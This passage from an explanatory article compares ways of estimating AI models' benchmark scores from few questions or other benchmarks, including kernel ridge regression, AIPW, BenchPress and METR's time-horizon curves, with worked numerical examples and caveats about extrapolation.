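| AIPW (a doubly robust estimator) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Kernel ridge regression was the most accurate method for language models of similar ability but one of the least accurate for stronger ones. It also put 24 percent of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 12 percent for the plain average. Only AIPW beat the plain average on stronger models, and the confidence intervals of those two methods overlapped.

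When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of language models, such as all of Qwen's, the error of kernel ridge regression stayed at 1.9 points, so unfamiliarity alone was not the problem. The regression had still learned from models across the whole range of scores, unlike in the harder test. The researchers caution that the held-out models probably varied less in performance than the usual test set, so this result is weaker evidence than the main experiments.

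Bowyer and colleagues report the size of the errors on stronger models but not their direction. The predictions were probably too low. For normally distributed errors that average zero, the mean absolute error is about 80 percent of the root-mean-square error. The ratio was about the same for models of similar ability, but it rose to 93 percent when the regression learned from the bottom half of models, as it would if nearly all the errors had the same sign. Even among similar models, the regression tended to underestimate the best models' scores and overestimate the worst models' scores.

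Attenuation bias can produce this pattern. Suppose earlier language models have true scores that average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and a score measured on a few questions has random noise with a standard deviation of 6. The best regression estimates a new model's true score by multiplying its measured score's distance from 40 by 100 / (100 + 36), or about 0.74. For models like the earlier ones, this reduces the typical error from 6 points to 5.1. For a new model with a true score of 80, the average prediction is 69.4, which is 10.6 points too low.

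Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found the same failure in a larger comparison of 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. They fitted the predictors on the weakest half of the language models and tested them on the strongest 30 percent. With 50 random questions, the mean absolute error was 4.6 points for the plain average and 13.6 for a ridge regression on the same questions. With 200 questions, the errors fell to 2.0 and 11.1.

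The extra questions reduced random error, but most of the regression's error was bias. One likely cause is that some questions were too hard for all the earlier language models. If none of them answered a question correctly, their results can't show how that question relates to the full score, and a ridge penalty sets its weight to zero. A correct answer from a stronger model then adds nothing to its predicted score.

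### Correcting the prediction with random questions

AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, treats each question as a case instead of each language model. The covariates are the earlier models' results on that question, and the label is the new model's result. The target population is all N questions, and the labelled sample is n of them chosen at random. A regression fitted on those n questions predicts the new model's result on every question, and the estimate is

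average prediction over all N questions + average of (result − prediction) over the n questions asked

This is the doubly robust estimate from the section on reweighting, with every weight equal to 1 because choosing questions at random leaves no covariate shift to correct.

For example, suppose a new language model gets 70 percent of 50 random questions right. The predictions average 60 percent on those questions but 56.2 percent on all 1,000, so the 50 questions were probably slightly easy. The predictions were ten points too low for this model on the 50 questions. Adding ten points to 56.2 corrects for that error and gives an estimate of 66.2 percent, which is below 70 because it allows for the easier questions.

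*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states the general result that a poor prediction function can lose much of the possible gain in precision but does not introduce bias. This is exactly true when the function does not depend on the labels used to correct it. Zhang and colleagues fit their regression on the same questions they use for the correction, so their estimate can be somewhat biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as n grows.

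The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual results. AIPW reduces the variance of the plain average by a fraction of at most about ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by up to a quarter and the typical error by up to 13 percent. For stronger models, Zhang and colleagues measured an average reduction of 12.6 percent with 50 questions. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage shrank to 2.3 percent with 200 questions.

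They also found that AIPW helped less when the new model's pattern of right and wrong answers differed from the earlier models' patterns. AIPW is still a safe choice for such a model if there are enough questions, but it is unlikely to save evaluators much money.

Asking more questions often helps more than changing the estimation method. Zhang and colleagues write that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even among similar models. Their average results support this only for stronger models, where the plain average had an error of 3.1 points with 100 random questions and AIPW had an error of 4.0 with 50. Among similar models, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best regression had an error of 2.7 with 50.

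Newer methods may improve on this. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites recent work showing that using a Bayesian model to choose questions one at a time can beat the random average for stronger models. *BayesAME* (2026) reports that a Bayesian extension of AIPW matches or outperforms the original.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict a language model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23 percent of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds, puts the benchmarks on a common scale and fits

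score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u · v

where u is a pair of numbers for the language model and v a pair for the benchmark. In blocks of the data with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90 percent of the variation between models. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points.

A stricter test covered 27 newer language models. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only on models released earlier, then revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

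Part of that improvement is automatic, because they count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median error over all 25 is only the third smallest of the errors on the 15 hidden scores. The error on the hidden scores is therefore larger than 2.6 points.

Recent training data also helped. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the 84 language models by release date into thirds and predicted the newest third from either the oldest or the middle third, with three scores revealed. Predictions were better with the middle third (p = 0.002). More recent models are usually also closer in ability to the newest ones, so the experiment does not show whether recency or similar ability improved the predictions. In another test, predictions got worse when they removed the language models whose scores correlated most strongly with the target's,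 which suggests that similarity matters.

BenchPress therefore needs similar models in its data and a few scores from the new model. It also inherits the problems of public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing only the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, about the size of the method's error. They present BenchPress as a way to decide which tests are worth running, and caution that running a benchmark can reveal failures that a predicted score would miss.

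### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems complete tasks on their own, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It gives an AI model tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the logistic function from the previous section, and β controls how fast success declines with each doubling of t. At t = h the probability of success is 50 percent, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the AI model completes 35 percent of 32-hour tasks and about 80 percent of 3-hour tasks.

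One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate its precision. The horizon refers to the human labour a task would take, not how long an AI system can work independently. An AI system may finish the same task much faster or slower.

Extrapolating to longer tasks is difficult because the test suite contains few of them. METR's January 2026 update expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Random errors in the estimates flatten the curve, as noise in any input does. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically twice the true times, horizons in that range will be about double their true length.

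The slope matters more as AI models improve. Suppose an AI model completes 75 percent of four-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. The curve reaches 50 percent at 14 hours with β = 0.6 and at 18 hours with β = 0.5. Both curves fit the data at four hours equally well. For a weaker model whose success rate is already 50 percent at four hours, the horizon is four hours with either slope.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its curves, which lowered recent AI models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but changed those of earlier models less. A plausible reason is that the penalty had made the curves too flat, which matters most when the 50 percent point lies near or beyond the longest tasks. METR wrote that, as AI models solved more of the suite, its results were becoming more sensitive to choices such as how to regularise the curves.

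METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public tracker, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The model's estimated time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the tracker's 228 tasks are that long. If a model had an even chance of solving each of five tasks, its success rate on them would usually be between 20 and 80 percent. Repeating the same five tasks would show how reliably the model solves them, but not how it would do on other tasks of the same length.

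METR considers this suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Adding a thousand ten-minute tasks would hardly help, because they would determine the curve only where AI models already succeed. In a progress report for February 2026, METR already described the suite as "nearly saturated" and said it needed longer tasks.

Longer tasks take a lot of work to build and calibrate. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 16 hours would require 2,400 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts. METR says its limited capacity may delay measurements of new AI models or lead it to skip some.

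### Forecasts from scaling trends

Researchers also forecast task performance from smaller language models or fewer attempts. A simple case is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* describes two ways to predict it for large k. One extends a power law fitted at small k, and the other estimates how p varies between tasks, which needs far fewer attempts.

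Pass@k at large k depends on the hardest tasks. Suppose p, the probability of solving a task in one attempt, is 0.5 for half the tasks in a benchmark. If p is zero for the other half, pass@5 is 48 percent and pass@500 is 50 percent. If p is 0.01 for the other half, pass@5 is 51 percent and pass@500 is 99.7 percent. A few attempts per task can barely distinguish the two cases, though their pass@500 scores differ by almost 50 points.

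Some forecasts across language models of different sizes have worked well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how, before training had finished, the company forecast the model's results on programming problems using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was quite accurate, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The report also describes a trend that reversed. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 did much better.

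However, a review of published results by Lourie, Hu and Cho, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change the trend completely. A forecast therefore needs evidence from the task it covers, since success on other tasks is weak support for it.

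### Test tasks and real work

Even an exact benchmark score may be a poor estimate of how well an AI system does a job. If the benchmark and the job contain the same kinds of task in different proportions, this is covariate shift, and weighting the results to match the job can improve the estimate. Suppose an AI model completes 80 percent of clearly specified tasks and 30 percent of vaguely specified ones. On a benchmark where 70 percent of tasks are clearly specified, it scores 65 percent. If only 30 percent of the job's tasks are clearly specified, the weighted estimate is 45 percent.

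The correction fails if vague tasks in the job are harder than vague tasks in the benchmark, and there is good reason to expect such differences. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically, so a score of 90 percent rarely means that a model can do 90 percent of the tasks the benchmark is named after. Tasks that are hard to check are missing from a benchmark much as galaxies with failed spectra are missing from a redshift sample. If AI models do worse on those tasks than on similar-looking ones with automatic checks, weighting the available results leaves the estimate too high.

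shash42 also argues that developers will find the simplest way to raise a benchmark score, which may not involve the skill that the benchmark was meant to measure. This is similar to the over-optimisation of reward models. A test can represent a job well when researchers design it and become less representative once developers start optimising for it.

The definition of success can change as well. In 2025, METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but reviewers found none of the code they examined ready to use without further work. Common problems were missing documentation, inadequate tests and poor code quality. This is a conditional shift, which reweighting the automatic scores would not remove, because the same work counts as a success under automatic scoring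 and a failure under human review.

That experiment was small and used an AI model from early 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. It still shows why evaluators need to check the scoring rule separately from the choice of tasks. METR says it is studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact.

BenchPress cannot settle this question, because both its inputs and its labels are benchmark scores. If most benchmarks leave out the same kinds of work, their scores can predict one another very well and still predict performance on that work poorly. To test how well benchmark scores predict performance on real tasks, evaluators need results from those tasks, scored by people who would use the results.

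### Measuring directly and forecasting a trend

Astronomers often cannot obtain a redshift for a faint galaxy, but evaluators with access to a new AI model can test it on a random sample of benchmark questions. If the model answers 70 percent of 200 questions correctly and the benchmark is very large, the standard error of the plain average is 3.2 percentage points. This estimate does not assume that the new model resembles earlier ones. Evaluators can also collect the necessary labels for longer tasks or real work if they have a suitable pool of tasks, reliable scoring and enough money.

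Trends can also hold beyond the data used to fit them, as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling did. METR's time horizons are a more mixed case. METR first estimated in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months, a rate that would multiply them by 2.4 in nine months. In January 2026, METR's author put the actual growth over nine months at a factor of about 6. Horizons had kept growing rapidly, as the trend implied, but a forecast at the original rate would have been too low by a factor of about 2.5.

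The analogy with covariate shift does not extend to forecasts like these. If the covariate is the calendar date, every labelled case is in the past and every target case is in the future, so there are no labelled cases from the target period to weight. An analyst can give recent AI models more weight in the fitted trend, but this reflects a judgement about which part of the past is most relevant and does not correct for sampling.

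The forecast depends heavily on which period the trend is fitted to. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days from AI models released since 2024 and about 196 days from the full series since 2019. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 275 hours at the faster rate and 58 hours at the slower one. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, since the 95 percent interval for Claude Mythos Preview alone covers about eight months of growth at the faster rate. A longer test suite would narrow that interval but could not show which growth rate will apply next year.
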